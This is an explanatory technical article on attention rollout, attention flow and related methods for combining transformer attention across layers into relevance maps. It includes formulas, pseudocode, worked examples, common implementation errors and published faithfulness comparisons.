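# Attention rollout, attention flow and other ways of combining attention across layers

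## What an attention map shows and what it leaves out

Attention rollout, attention flow and related methods estimate how much each part of a transformer's input contributed to the model's output. A transformer is a neural network that handles text, images and other data as a sequence of vectors, and it uses a mechanism called attention to move information between positions in that sequence. Attention produces tables of weights whenever the model runs, and researchers have plotted these tables since the architecture first appeared. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, included some example plots, and suggested that attention might make models easier to interpret. But an image classifier of moderate size produces more than a hundred such tables for one picture, and no single table shows how much each part of the picture contributed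 to the answer. Rollout and related methods combine the tables into one map.

### Inside an encoder transformer

The model first turns its input into tokens, each a vector of fixed length. In text, a token is a word or a piece of a word. For images, *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard design, the vision transformer (ViT). A ViT cuts the image into square patches, flattens each patch into a list of pixel values, multiplies that list by a learned matrix, and adds a vector that encodes the patch's position. A 224 by 224 pixel image cut into 16 by 16 pixel patches gives a 14 by 14 grid, or 196 tokens. The model then adds a CLS token at the front, which corresponds to no part of the image. This token starts as a learned constant and gathers information from the patches as it passes through the network, and the classifier receives only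 its final vector.

The 197 tokens then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in Dosovitskiy and colleagues' ViT-Base. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately.

For attention, the layer computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector from each token. The score for token i drawing on token j is the dot product of i's query with j's key, divided by the square root of the vectors' dimension. Softmax turns all the scores for token i into positive weights that sum to 1, and token i receives the average of the value vectors under those weights. The attention matrix A holds these weights, with one row for each receiving token and one column for each token it draws on. In an encoder such as a ViT, every token can draw on every other. In a decoder, which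 generates text from left to right, a token can't draw on later ones.

A layer runs several such computations side by side. Each one is a head, with its own learned queries, keys and values and therefore its own attention matrix. ViT-Base has 12 heads per layer. The layer joins their outputs and multiplies the result by another learned matrix, the output projection. A residual connection then adds the layer's input to its output, so that each token keeps part of its earlier vector, and the MLP has a residual connection of its own. Normalization steps rescale the vectors to keep their size under control. (The ViT normalizes before each part of the layer, the original transformer after it.)

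Written out for one position i of a ViT layer with H heads and n tokens, this is

$$u_i = z_i + \sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{n} A^{(h)}_{ij}\,\mathrm{LN}(z_j)\,W_V^{(h)}W_O^{(h)}, \qquad z_i^{\text{new}} = u_i + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(u_i)).$$

Here z_i is the vector that enters the layer, LN is normalization, W_V is the matrix that produces a head's values, and W_O is that head's part of the output projection. The attention matrix contains only the factor A_ij from the two formulas.

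### What one attention matrix records

Every attention matrix is row-stochastic, meaning its entries are never negative and each row sums to 1. The column sums are not fixed, so one token can receive a large weight in every row while another receives almost none. Averages and products of row-stochastic matrices are also row-stochastic. (For a product, if A and B are row-stochastic and 1 is a column of ones, then B1 = 1 and A1 = 1, so AB1 = A1 = 1.) This is convenient for methods that combine layers, because each row of the result can still be read as a set of shares.

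The weights in a token's row are the proportions of an average, but because they sum to 1, they are easy to misread as shares of responsibility. No weight is negative, so a patch that counts against the predicted class can have the same weight as one that counts for it. Softmax also makes the weights sum to 1 even when the head has no useful information to add for that token.

The output also depends on parts of the equation outside A. A token with a large weight adds little if its vector is short after multiplication by W_V and W_O. Two heads can attend to the same token and add vectors that cancel. A also omits the term z_i, which carries the token's own earlier content, and anything the MLP does to the mixture afterwards.

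*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) showed that, apart from the missing factors, different attention weights can produce the same head output. When the sequence is sufficiently longer than the head's value vectors, some of those vectors are linear combinations of others, and in general infinitely many row-stochastic matrices give exactly the same output. Part of the pattern in A therefore has no effect on anything downstream. The result applies to ViT-Base, where the value vectors have 64 entries and the sequence has 197 tokens.

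The case for using attention anyway is that only attention moves information between positions. The MLP and the normalization work on one position at a time, so if something in patch 40 influenced the CLS token, it got there through attention in one or more layers. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) defends rollout on roughly this ground, but says that the "influence" rollout describes is propagation through attention, not the exact evolution of the hidden vectors. That seems the right way to read any map that uses attention weights alone.

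### Why a single layer misleads

In the first layer, each position holds only its own token, so attention to position j is attention to input j. From the second layer on, a position can hold a mix of inputs, and attention to it is no longer attention to a single input. Suppose that after layer 1, the vector at a patch of sky is 30% sky and 70% a bird's beak from elsewhere in the image. If the CLS token gives that position a weight of 0.5 in layer 2, a heatmap of layer 2 highlights the sky, even though, according to the weights, 0.35 of the CLS token's new content comes from the beak and only 0.15 from the sky.

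Brunner and colleagues measured how far this mixing goes in BERT, a 12-layer language encoder, on 408 short texts. For every position and layer, they computed how sensitive the hidden vector was to each input token, as a share of the total sensitivity. The median share of a position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, another token contributed the most at 30% of positions. These figures are based on gradients, which describe small changes around one input, so they are better evidence of the trend than of exact proportions.

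Mixing does not erase a token's identity, however. The same study trained a linear map to predict which input token a hidden vector belonged to, and it was right for 93% of tokens even in the last layer. The context that BERT mixes in also comes mostly from nearby words. So attention to a position in a late layer is often a usable hint about the input around that position, at least in text. This may be less true for images, because Dosovitskiy and colleagues found heads in the lowest layers of a ViT that already attend to most of the image, so content from distant patches can mix from the start.

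In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) distinguish "embedding attention" from "token attention", which heatmaps tend to conflate. The model computes embedding attention, the weight on a position in the layer below, but the reader of a heatmap usually wants token attention, the weight on an original input. In their experiments, embedding attention was mostly a poor substitute for token attention. Raw attention, the weights of a single layer not combined across layers, is still in common use. *Clinical Application of Vision Transformers for Melanoma Classification* (2025), for example, averages the heads within each layer, takes the CLS row, and presents it as the relevance of each patch of skin.

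### From many matrices to one map

A model with L layers and H heads produces L × H attention matrices per input. For ViT-Base, that is 144 matrices of 197 by 197, or about 5.6 million numbers. Methods that combine attention across layers reduce these matrices to a relevance map with one score per input token. For ViT-Base, the map has 196 scores, one per patch, on a 14 by 14 grid that software enlarges to the size of the image. This enlargement creates the smooth contours of a typical heatmap, but the method itself cannot locate anything more finely than a patch.

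Four families of methods do this:

- Attention rollout averages the heads in each layer, mixes the result with the identity matrix to represent the residual connection, and multiplies the layers together.
- Attention flow treats the attention weights as capacities of pipes in a network and computes the maximum flow between an output token and each input token.
- Gradient-weighted attention multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of one class's score with respect to that weight, and then combines the layers.
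- Relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and passes it backward through all the layers, including the MLPs, under rules meant to keep its total constant.

Rollout and flow use only the attention matrices, which are the same whichever class the user asks about. Their maps are therefore class-agnostic, so a photograph of a cat and a dog gets one map for both. Gradient-weighted attention and relevance propagation can produce class-specific maps, with a different map for each class, because they start from a particular class's score. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), which applies rollout to factory images, states that the map estimates what each patch contributes to the CLS token, regardless of which class scores highest.

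Rollout in its usual form also needs an architecture with full attention matrices over one fixed set of tokens and a CLS row to read from. Many newer vision models restrict attention to local windows, merge tokens between layers, or replace softmax attention with a mechanism that needs less computation. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) benchmarked attribution methods on seven transformer-based vision models in *Does Explainability Transfer?* and could compute rollout on only one, the plain ViT.

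Much of the demand for these maps comes from medical imaging, where clinicians want to see which tissue a prediction depends on. Cheng, Lama and colleagues (2025), in *Synergistic H&E and IHC image analysis by AI predicts cancer biomarkers*, trained a transformer on slides from colorectal and breast tumours, with each token representing a whole tile of tissue. They used rollout to estimate each tile's influence. They also made a second kind of heatmap by multiplying each tile's attention score by the classification score the model gives that tile on its own, which restores some of the class information that attention lacks. Combined attention is also used for purposes other than explanation. In *Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers* (2026), a device uses it to choose which image patches to send to a server, which then classifies the image from those patches.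 A poor map measurably lowers accuracy in that system, but it can go unnoticed in a clinic because it may still look good.

### Faithful or merely plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, draw the distinction that most later work relies on. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. For a relevance map, it is easier to work with a narrower definition of faithfulness, the degree to which the map's scores match the effect of the inputs on the model's output. They argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property, since any explanation simplifies the model and will fail on some inputs.

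They also argue that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness, because a person who could tell whether the map was right would already understand the model and would not need the map. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but the highlights would have no connection to how the model decided.

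People often judge attention maps by eye. Gosthipaty and Paul (2022), in the programming tutorial *Investigating Vision Transformer representations*, compare rollout maps from several models and name one model's plot the best without testing the ranking. Comparison with human gaze has the same limitation, however careful the measurement. Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, fine-tuned a ViT's attention weights on records of where people look in photographs. The model's attention maps moved closer to human gaze on all five measures used, and its classification accuracy stayed level, but the gaze measures don't test whether the maps became more faithful.

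Localization, which is how well a map matches a box or outline that a person has drawn around the object, is also separate from faithfulness. If a classifier recognizes boats by the water around them, a faithful map would highlight the water and score badly on localization, while a map that neatly outlined the boat would misrepresent what the model uses. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026), a review of visual explanation methods, similarly notes that a sharp map can be unfaithful and that a faithful map can expose an unwanted shortcut.

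The usual way to measure faithfulness is a perturbation test, which doesn't rely on human judgments of the map. The tester ranks the tokens by their scores in the map, removes them in that order, and records the model's output after each step. Removing a token can mean blanking out an image patch or replacing a word with a placeholder. If the map is faithful, removing the top-ranked tokens should make the predicted class's score fall quickly, and removing the bottom-ranked ones should hardly change it. In the insertion version, the tester starts with a blank or blurred image and restores the top-ranked patches first.

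Jacovi and Goldberg note that heatmaps, and the removal tests built on them, assume that different parts of the input contribute independently to the prediction. If two patches each suffice for the prediction, removing either one alone changes almost nothing, so a test that removes single patches would rate both as irrelevant. Other tests make other assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis largely about measuring faithfulness, concludes that their results can vary across tasks and models. A claim that a map is faithful therefore needs to include which test was used.

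## Computing attention rollout, step by step

Abnar and Zuidema proposed rollout for text models. Later the same year, Dosovitskiy and colleagues used it to draw the attention maps in their ViT paper, and it has been common in vision since. The method treats a layer as much simpler than it is. It assumes that attention averages the vectors entering the layer, not value vectors computed from them, and that the layer adds this average to its input and does nothing else. If the rows of V are the token vectors, layer l then computes

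$$V^{(l)} = V^{(l-1)} + A_l V^{(l-1)} = (I + A_l)\,V^{(l-1)}.$$

Here A_l is the layer's attention matrix averaged over heads, and I is the identity matrix, which represents the residual connection. The rows of I + A_l sum to 2, so Abnar and Zuidema halve the matrix to make them sum to 1, which gives attention and the residual connection equal weight. Rollout is the product of these mixed matrices over all the layers:

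$$M_l = 0.5A_l + 0.5I, \qquad R = M_L M_{L-1}\cdots M_1.$$

The first layer is on the right because it acts on the input first. Entry R_ij estimates the share of position i's final vector that comes from input token j.

### Extracting and multiplying the matrices

Most current software does not keep the attention matrices. According to Hugging Face's *Attention backends*, the documentation for a widely used model library, basic attention builds the full matrix in memory, while optimized versions rearrange the computation to reduce memory traffic. By default, the library uses PyTorch's built-in attention function, which does not return the weights, so the user has to request the basic version, called "eager". Other libraries need a similar change. For example, a Hugging Face demonstration for timm, a collection of vision models, turns off the optimized version before loading the model.

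The model should also be in evaluation mode, which turns dropout off. In training mode, the dropout step after softmax sets random attention weights to zero and enlarges the others. InterpretDL, an interpretation toolkit, captures the weights after this step, so it would record the altered values. As a quick check, every row of every captured matrix should sum to 1.

With the matrices in hand, the rest is short. In this pseudocode, the special tokens come first in the sequence:

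```
R = identity(n)
for heads in layers:                 # first layer to last
    A = mean(heads)                  # average over heads: n x n
    M = 0.5 * A + 0.5 * identity(n)
    R = M @ R                        # the new layer goes on the left

scores  = R[CLS, num_special:]       # CLS row without special tokens
grid    = reshape(scores, rows, cols)
heatmap = upsample(grid, image_height, image_width)
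```

The loop matches the code in PyHealth, a library of models for health records. That code also accepts a target class but ignores it, since rollout gives the same result for every class. Implementations usually average the heads, though some take the maximum or minimum.

The product only makes sense if row and column j refer to the same token in every layer. In the forum post *Visualizing Attention Maps in SwinV2*, a user tried to apply rollout to SwinV2, a vision transformer that restricts attention to windows and merges patches between stages. The matrices were 144 by 144 in the first three stages and 36 by 36 in the last, so the user could not multiply them all and wondered about multiplying only the first three. That would run without an error, but the result would be meaningless because the same index refers to different parts of the image in different stages. The first stage has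 16 separate windows of 144 tokens, while the third has a single window whose 144 merged tokens cover the whole image.

### The product as a sum over paths

Abnar and Zuidema explain rollout with a graph that has one node for every token at every layer. An edge connects each node to each node in the layer below, and its weight is the corresponding entry of M. They read this weight as the proportion of information that passes along the edge. The amount that passes along a whole path is then the product of its edge weights, and the total between two nodes is the sum over all the paths that join them. Matrix multiplication computes exactly this sum:

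$$R_{ij} = \sum_{k_1,\ldots,k_{L-1}} (M_L)_{i k_{L-1}}\,(M_{L-1})_{k_{L-1}k_{L-2}}\cdots(M_1)_{k_1 j}.$$

A small example has two layers and three tokens: the CLS token C and two patches, a and b. After mixing in the identity, the rows of layer 1 are

- C: (0.6, 0.2, 0.2)
- a: (0, 0.6, 0.4)
- b: (0, 0, 1)

and the layer 2 row of C is (0.6, 0.4, 0). Each path from C down to a patch passes through one of three positions between the layers.

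| Position between the layers | Path from C to a | Path from C to b |
|---|---|---|
| C | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 |
| a | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 |
| b | 0 × 0 = 0 | 0 × 1 = 0 |
| **Total** | **0.36** | **0.28** |

The path from C to itself also has weight 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the rollout row of C is (0.36, 0.36, 0.28). Before mixing, the raw attention of C in layer 2 is (0.2, 0.8, 0), so a heatmap of that layer would give patch b no weight. Rollout gives b 0.28 because its content had already reached both C and a in layer 1.

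The same thing happens in real models. In her blog post *attention flow* (2020), Abnar looks at a six-layer model that predicts whether the missing verb in "The key to the cabinets" is singular or plural. In layer 1, the verb's position attends mostly to "key", and in layer 3, the CLS token attends mostly to the verb's position. These two strong edges form part of a path from "key" to the classifier. No single layer shows this path, and the CLS token's attention in the last layer is almost uniform, which suggests that no word matters more than another.

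Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, treats the product as a Markov chain. A walker starts at the CLS token above the last layer and moves down one layer at a time, choosing the next token with the probabilities in the current token's row. The rollout score of a patch is the probability that the walk ends there. Because of the identity matrix, the walker stays on the same token with probability at least one half at each layer.

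In ViT-Base, about 10^25 paths connect the CLS token to any one patch, so a rollout score is a sum of that many mostly tiny terms. The identity between path sums and matrix entries also holds for decoders. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) proves it for attention matrices with a residual term, and uses it to bound how strongly a token's vector can respond to a change in an earlier token. The path sum there helps set an upper limit on influence, which is a weaker claim than assigning each token a share of it, as rollout does.

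### Reading out and scaling the heatmap

The classifier in a ViT receives only the final CLS vector, so the map comes from the CLS row of R. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, describe the usual readout, which removes the special tokens, reshapes the remaining scores to the patch grid, and enlarges the grid to the image size by bilinear interpolation. The number of special tokens depends on the model. Gosthipaty and Paul remove two for distilled models, which have an extra token for learning from a teacher network. The DINOv2 models that Rola tested have a CLS token and up to four "registers", extra learned tokens that correspond to no patch.

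Removing the special tokens also removes their share of the total. In the three-token example, the patch scores sum to 0.64, because 0.36 of the row belongs to the CLS token itself. Most software then rescales the scores for display, and the choice of scaling can change the picture a great deal:

| Scaling | Patch a | Patch b |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Divide by the sum over patches | 0.56 | 0.44 |
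| Divide by the maximum | 1 | 0.78 |
| Min-max | 1 | 0 |

Min-max scaling subtracts the lowest score and divides by the range, so the lowest patch always becomes 0 and the highest 1. A ViT-Base map whose scores all lie between 0.0050 and 0.0052 is nearly flat, but after min-max scaling it can show as much contrast as any other map. Knights scales rollout maps this way, and it is common elsewhere. Gosthipaty and Paul divide by the maximum, which at least preserves the ratios between patches.

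Neither scaling changes the ranking of the patches, so a perturbation test that depends only on their order gives the same result. But scaling can mislead readers when they look at the map or compare two images that the software has scaled separately. A simple remedy is to print the lowest and highest unscaled scores next to the heatmap. Another is to divide each score by the sum over patches and multiply by the number of patches, so that 1 means an average patch in every image, and to keep the colour scale fixed across images.

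The overlay can also be misaligned. Gosthipaty and Paul's code resizes the picture to 256 by 256 pixels and gives the model the central 224 by 224, but stretches the map over the whole original picture. At the edges, this shifts the highlights by about 6% of the picture's width, or one patch. The map should cover only the crop the model received.

### Errors that still produce a plausible map

If a and b attend only to themselves in layer 2 of the example, multiplying the matrices in the wrong order, as M_1M_2, changes the row of C from (0.36, 0.36, 0.28) to (0.36, 0.44, 0.20). The result is still a valid set of shares, so the mistake is easy to miss.

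Published formulas make this mistake easy. Chefer and colleagues number layers from the output, so their layer 1 is the last layer. Their product runs from layer 1 on the left to layer B on the right, which is correct with their numbering but reversed if layers are numbered from the input, as is usual. *GMAR* (2025), which proposes a gradient-based variant, writes rollout as a product over l from 1 to L without stating whether each new matrix goes on the left or the right.

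Software can reorder the layers too. Gosthipaty and Paul's rollout function takes the matrices in whatever order a dictionary returns them. If that order is alphabetical, block 10 comes before block 2.

A fully reversed product can be detected by replacing every row of the last layer's attention matrix, except the CLS row, with random rows. Only the CLS row in that layer can affect the classifier, so the map should stay the same, but it changes if the matrices were multiplied in reverse order.

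Many papers and programs use I + A without the factor of 0.5. Chefer and colleagues write rollout this way, and the code in Towhee, a machine-learning library, comments out the line that would normalize the rows. Each matrix in the product is then twice as large, so the product is 2^L times as large, or 4,096 times for 12 layers. Any of the scalings above removes the difference. *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context* (2026) also uses I + A, but summarizes the result by its stable rank, a ratio of matrix norms that does not depend on scale. The factor of 2^L matters if someone applies a fixed threshold or compares unscaled scores from models of different depth. In a deep model, it can also exceed the range of 16-bit numbers.

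Leaving out the identity matrix altogether changes the result. In the example, the product of the raw attention matrices gives C the row (0.04, 0.24, 0.72), so patch b now scores three times as high as patch a. Dosovitskiy and colleagues briefly describe averaging the heads and multiplying the layers but don't mention the identity, so a reader who follows their description literally may get different maps from those of the standard method.

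**Normalizing the wrong dimension.** Some programs set the lowest attention weights to zero before multiplying, so the rows no longer sum to 1 and need normalizing again. The timm demonstration discards the lowest 90% by default, but it then divides column j by the sum of row j because of how PyTorch lines up dimensions. This changes the proportions within each row and raises the scores of tokens whose own rows lost the most weight. Another script on Hugging Face adds the missing dimension, so it correctly divides each row by its own sum. The two versions agree when every row already sums to 1, so a test that discards no weights would not find the error.

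InterpretDL reshapes every map to 14 by 14. A model with 8-pixel patches splits a 224-pixel image into a 28 by 28 grid, and its 784 scores fill exactly four 14 by 14 grids. InterpretDL would show the first of these as the map of the whole image, even though it holds only scores from the top quarter, in scrambled order.

### Cost

Abnar and Zuidema give the cost of rollout as order L n², for L layers and n tokens. With ordinary matrix multiplication, the loop above costs more than that. Multiplying two dense n by n matrices takes order n³ operations, so the full product takes order L n³. The lower figure applies if only the CLS row is needed, since a row vector can pass through the layers from last to first:

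```
r = zeros(n);  r[CLS] = 1
for heads in reversed(layers):       # last layer to first
    r = 0.5 * r + 0.5 * (r @ mean(heads))
```

The result equals the CLS row of R. For ViT-Base, the full product takes about 84 million multiplications and the row version about 430,000, both small compared with running the model. The difference matters more for long sequences. With 4,097 tokens, the full product takes roughly 750 billion multiplications and the row version fewer than 200 million.

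Memory may then be the tighter limit. At that length, the 144 matrices of a model shaped like ViT-Base take up almost 10 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers. Averaging the heads as each layer runs reduces this to 0.8 gigabytes. The full product can be computed while keeping only a single running matrix, because it uses the layers in the order the model computes them, but the row version can't start until the last layer has run.

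The row version also works for models that average all the final token vectors instead of using a CLS token. The starting vector then has 1/n in every position, and the result is the mean of the rows of R. *Source code for osc.viz.rollout* has an option for such models. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* ranks medical measurements in a table by their column sums in R, which is equivalent because each sum is n times the column's mean.

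### What the linear model leaves out

Rollout would describe the flow of vectors exactly in a network with only fixed attention weights and residual connections. *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026) describes rollout as a simplification of this kind, and builds a toy ViT with three single-head layers to study a gradient-weighted variant. A real transformer also has value and output projections, MLPs and normalization, which the attention matrices don't capture. Its attention weights also depend on the input, so a patch can affect the result by changing where other tokens attend, even if little of its own content reaches the CLS token.

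Even in the simplified network, a rollout score is not a contribution to the prediction. If z_j is the input vector of token j and w_c is the classifier's weight vector for class c, the score for that class is, apart from a constant bias,

$$s_c = 2^L \sum_j R_{\mathrm{CLS},j}\,(w_c \cdot z_j).$$

Rollout omits the last factor, which depends on the class and determines the sign of each patch's contribution. Suppose this factor is 1 for patch a and −3 for patch b in the example. Their contributions are then in the ratio 0.36 to −0.84, so patch b lowers the class score by more than patch a raises it. The rollout map, however, gives both patches positive scores, with patch a's slightly higher. Chefer and colleagues make the same objection to rollout on real models, where positive and negative contributions that should cancel can instead add up to a high score.

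Later work added some of the missing parts. According to *TensorLens* (2026), Kobayashi and colleagues added the output projection to the analysis of attention in 2020, residual connections and normalization in 2021, and the MLP in 2023. Modarressi and colleagues (2022) multiplied the matrices from the 2021 analysis across layers, as rollout does with plain attention. *TensorLens* represents the whole transformer, including all these parts, as a higher-order tensor.

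Rola's measurements on DINOv2-L, a 24-layer vision model trained without labels, show how far rollout can depart from the real network's behaviour. In the rollout matrix averaged over 512 images, even the two most different rows share 99.8% of their weight. If attention mixed the tokens as rollout assumes, every position would end up with nearly the same vector. But the model's patch vectors are good enough for labelling individual pixels and estimating depth, so they can't be interchangeable. Either something that rollout omits keeps them distinct, or rollout is wrong to weight attention and the residual connection equally for this model, which learns its own scaling factors. Rola takes the result as a warning about rollout, since the model itself works well.

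## Computing attention flow, and how it compared with rollout

Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention flow alongside rollout, using the same graph and edge weights. Rollout treats each weight as a proportion, while flow treats it as a capacity, the most the edge can carry. An input token's score is the largest amount that could flow between that token and the final CLS node if no other token's flow took up capacity.

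### Maximum flow on the attention graph

A flow network is a directed graph with a source s, a target t and a capacity c(u,v) on each edge. A flow assigns an amount f(u,v) to every edge. No edge may carry more than its capacity, and at every node except s and t, the amount coming in must equal the amount going out (conservation). The maximum flow is the largest total that can leave the source under these rules:

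$$\max_f \sum_v f(s,v) \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le f(u,v) \le c(u,v), \qquad \sum_u f(u,v) = \sum_w f(v,w) \ \text{ for } v \neq s,t.$$

A cut is a set of edges whose removal leaves no path from s to t. The maximum flow equals the smallest total capacity of any cut (the max-flow min-cut theorem), so small cases are easy to check by hand.

Abnar and Zuidema described the construction only briefly. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Siber and colleagues, 2022) formalized it. For an encoder with n tokens and L layers, the network has L + 1 columns of n nodes, one for the input and one for the output of each layer. An edge runs from token j in one column to token i in the next, and its capacity is the head-averaged attention from i to j, optionally mixed with the identity matrix as in rollout. The source connects to the input token whose score the user wants, and the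 final CLS node connects to the target. These source and target edges need unlimited capacity so that they don't restrict the flow.

In pseudocode, the input token and the final CLS node can serve directly as source and target:

```
G = empty directed graph
for l in 1..L:                       # M[l] = 0.5 * A[l] + 0.5 * identity(n)
    for i, j in all pairs of tokens:
        G.add_edge((l-1, j), (l, i), capacity = M[l][i, j])

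for j in patches:                    # one maximum-flow problem per patch
    score[j] = max_flow_value(G, source = (0, j), target = (L, CLS))
```

For ViT-Base, the graph has 2,561 nodes and about 466,000 edges, and a full map requires solving 196 maximum-flow problems. Abnar and Zuidema run the flow from output to input, while Metzger and colleagues run it from input to output, but reversing every edge doesn't change the maximum flow.

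### Smallest edges instead of products

Rollout multiplies the edge weights along a path, but in flow a path can carry only as much as its smallest edge allows. With the matrices of the three-token example, the paths from C have these capacities:

| Position between the layers | Path from C to a | Path from C to b |
|---|---|---|
| C | min(0.6, 0.2) = 0.2 | min(0.6, 0.2) = 0.2 |
| a | min(0.4, 0.6) = 0.4 | min(0.4, 0.4) = 0.4 |
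| b | min(0, 0) = 0 | min(0, 1) = 0 |
| **Maximum flow** | **0.6** | **0.6** |

The two patches tie under flow, although rollout gave them 0.36 and 0.28. Rollout multiplies the weights along each path, so the path through position a adds less to b's score (0.4 × 0.4) than to a's (0.4 × 0.6). In flow, the upper edge already limits both paths to 0.4, so the extra capacity of the lower edge to a makes no difference.

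Adding up the rows of the table works here because, with two layers, no two paths to the same patch share an edge. In deeper networks, paths to the same patch do share edges. If we added a third layer whose edge from C to C had a capacity of 0.5, the two paths to a that use this edge could carry only 0.5 between them, not 0.6. Flow therefore needs an optimization algorithm, while rollout needs only matrix multiplication.

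Flow scores also can't be read as shares of a total. The flow from C to its own input is 0.6 as well, so the three scores sum to 1.8, whereas the rollout row sums to 1. Each score is computed separately, with the full capacity of the network available to one token. If a and b must receive flow at the same time, the total is only 0.8, because they share the 0.4 capacity of the upper edge from C to a. Adding the flow scores of several patches can therefore overstate the score of the region they form, which has to be computed as its own maximum-flow problem, with the source connected to all of the region's patches.

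Cuts at the two ends of the network also suggest why flow maps tend to look flat. The edges at the final CLS node have a total capacity of 1, because its row sums to 1. The edges at input token j have a total capacity of (1 + k_j)/2, where k_j is the sum of column j in the first layer's attention matrix. The flow can't exceed either number. A deep encoder has many routes between the two ends, and if their capacity never runs short, these are the only limits that matter. Every token with k_j of at least 1 would then score exactly 1, and the first layer alone would determine the scores of the rest. A quick comparison of the flow scores with the smaller of the two limits shows how close a given ViT comes to this extreme. In one decoder examined in *RIFT* (Jin, Dong and Li, 2026), the flow exactly equalled the limit at the output end.

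### The experiments of 2020

Abnar and Zuidema compared raw attention, rollout and flow on subject-verb agreement, the task of predicting whether a verb is singular or plural, as in the "key to the cabinets" example. This task suits the comparison because it is clear which word should matter. They trained a small encoder with 6 layers, 8 heads per layer and vectors of length 128, which reached an accuracy of 0.96.

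They used two references for the importance of each token. Blank-out replaces one token at a time with a placeholder and records how much the probability of the correct class changes. Input gradients measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in a token's vector. For 2,000 test sentences, they computed the rank correlation between each reference and the CLS row of each map. These are the mean correlations with blank-out when the map starts from the CLS token at each layer:

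| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

At the last layer, which feeds the classifier, rollout and flow both correlate far better with blank-out scores than raw attention does. The difference between the two is only 0.01, which is negligible because the correlations vary between sentences with a standard deviation of more than 0.2. With input gradients as the reference, the correlations are 0.46 for raw attention, 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow. Abnar and Zuidema concluded that flow is more reliable than rollout, but at the last layer only the gradient comparison supports this.

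Raw attention in layer 1 correlates with blank-out at 0.69, almost as well as rollout or flow over all six layers. So the experiment shows that combining layers beats the last layer alone, but gives little evidence that it beats the first. In layer 1, rollout and flow correlate with blank-out at only 0.32, although they differ from raw attention there only by the identity matrix. In the CLS row, this matrix changes the ranking of just one entry, the CLS token's own. The lower correlation therefore presumably comes from including the CLS token, which a relevance map normally leaves out. Without it, all three methods would agree in layer 1, and the figures for later layers could change too.

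A second test, on a DistilBERT model (a compressed version of BERT) already fine-tuned for sentiment analysis, gave much weaker results. The last-layer correlations with input gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. The test used only 100 sentences, and the standard deviations were about 0.2, so it gives little reason to prefer one method over another. Abnar and Zuidema also looked at how BERT fills in a hidden pronoun in two sentences. In "Mary convinced John of … love", only flow matched the model's preference between "his" and "her". In the other sentence, both flow and rollout matched the model's preference.

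A high correlation with gradients means that the map contains some of the same information as the model's local sensitivity, which is useful when the map was computed without looking at the output. It doesn't establish that the map is faithful, because gradients describe only the effect of very small changes. A model can be so confident that the gradient for a decisive word is close to zero, even though removing the word would reverse the answer. A low correlation is ambiguous for the same reason, so the DistilBERT figures could mean that the attention maps are poor, that the gradients are, or both. Abnar and Zuidema reported no blank-out results for that model that might have settled the question.

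Blank-out comes closer to measuring faithfulness because it involves changing the input and observing the model. However, like any test that removes one token at a time, it underestimates the importance of redundant words.

Chefer and colleagues criticized the evaluation for comparing the new methods only with raw attention, and for using no benchmark whose relevance labels are independent of the network. The first criticism is fair, but the second is less convincing, because such labels don't test whether a method is faithful to the network.

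### Flow in later comparisons

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, ran a broader perturbation test with BERT classifiers on five text datasets. They masked the top-ranked 10% to 90% of tokens in steps of 10% and averaged the resulting drop in the predicted class's probability, so higher scores are better.

| | SST-2 | IMDB | Yelp | Amazon | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
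| Raw attention | 0.348 | 0.329 | 0.383 | 0.353 | 0.301 |
| Rollout | 0.322 | 0.354 | 0.260 | 0.304 | 0.249 |
| Flow | 0.371 | 0.313 | 0.398 | 0.388 | 0.352 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.401 | 0.350 | 0.409 | 0.434 | 0.393 |

Flow beats rollout on every dataset except IMDB, which fits Abnar and Zuidema's preference for flow. More surprisingly, rollout does worse than raw attention on four of the five datasets. Integrated gradients, a standard method that averages input gradients and doesn't use attention, beats flow on all five. However, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht use a slightly different version of flow from the original. They leave out the identity matrix and compute a single flow from all final positions to all input tokens, instead of a separate flow for each token. They report that this flow spread its scores almost evenly on an example sentence, and they get better results by building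 gradients into the capacities.

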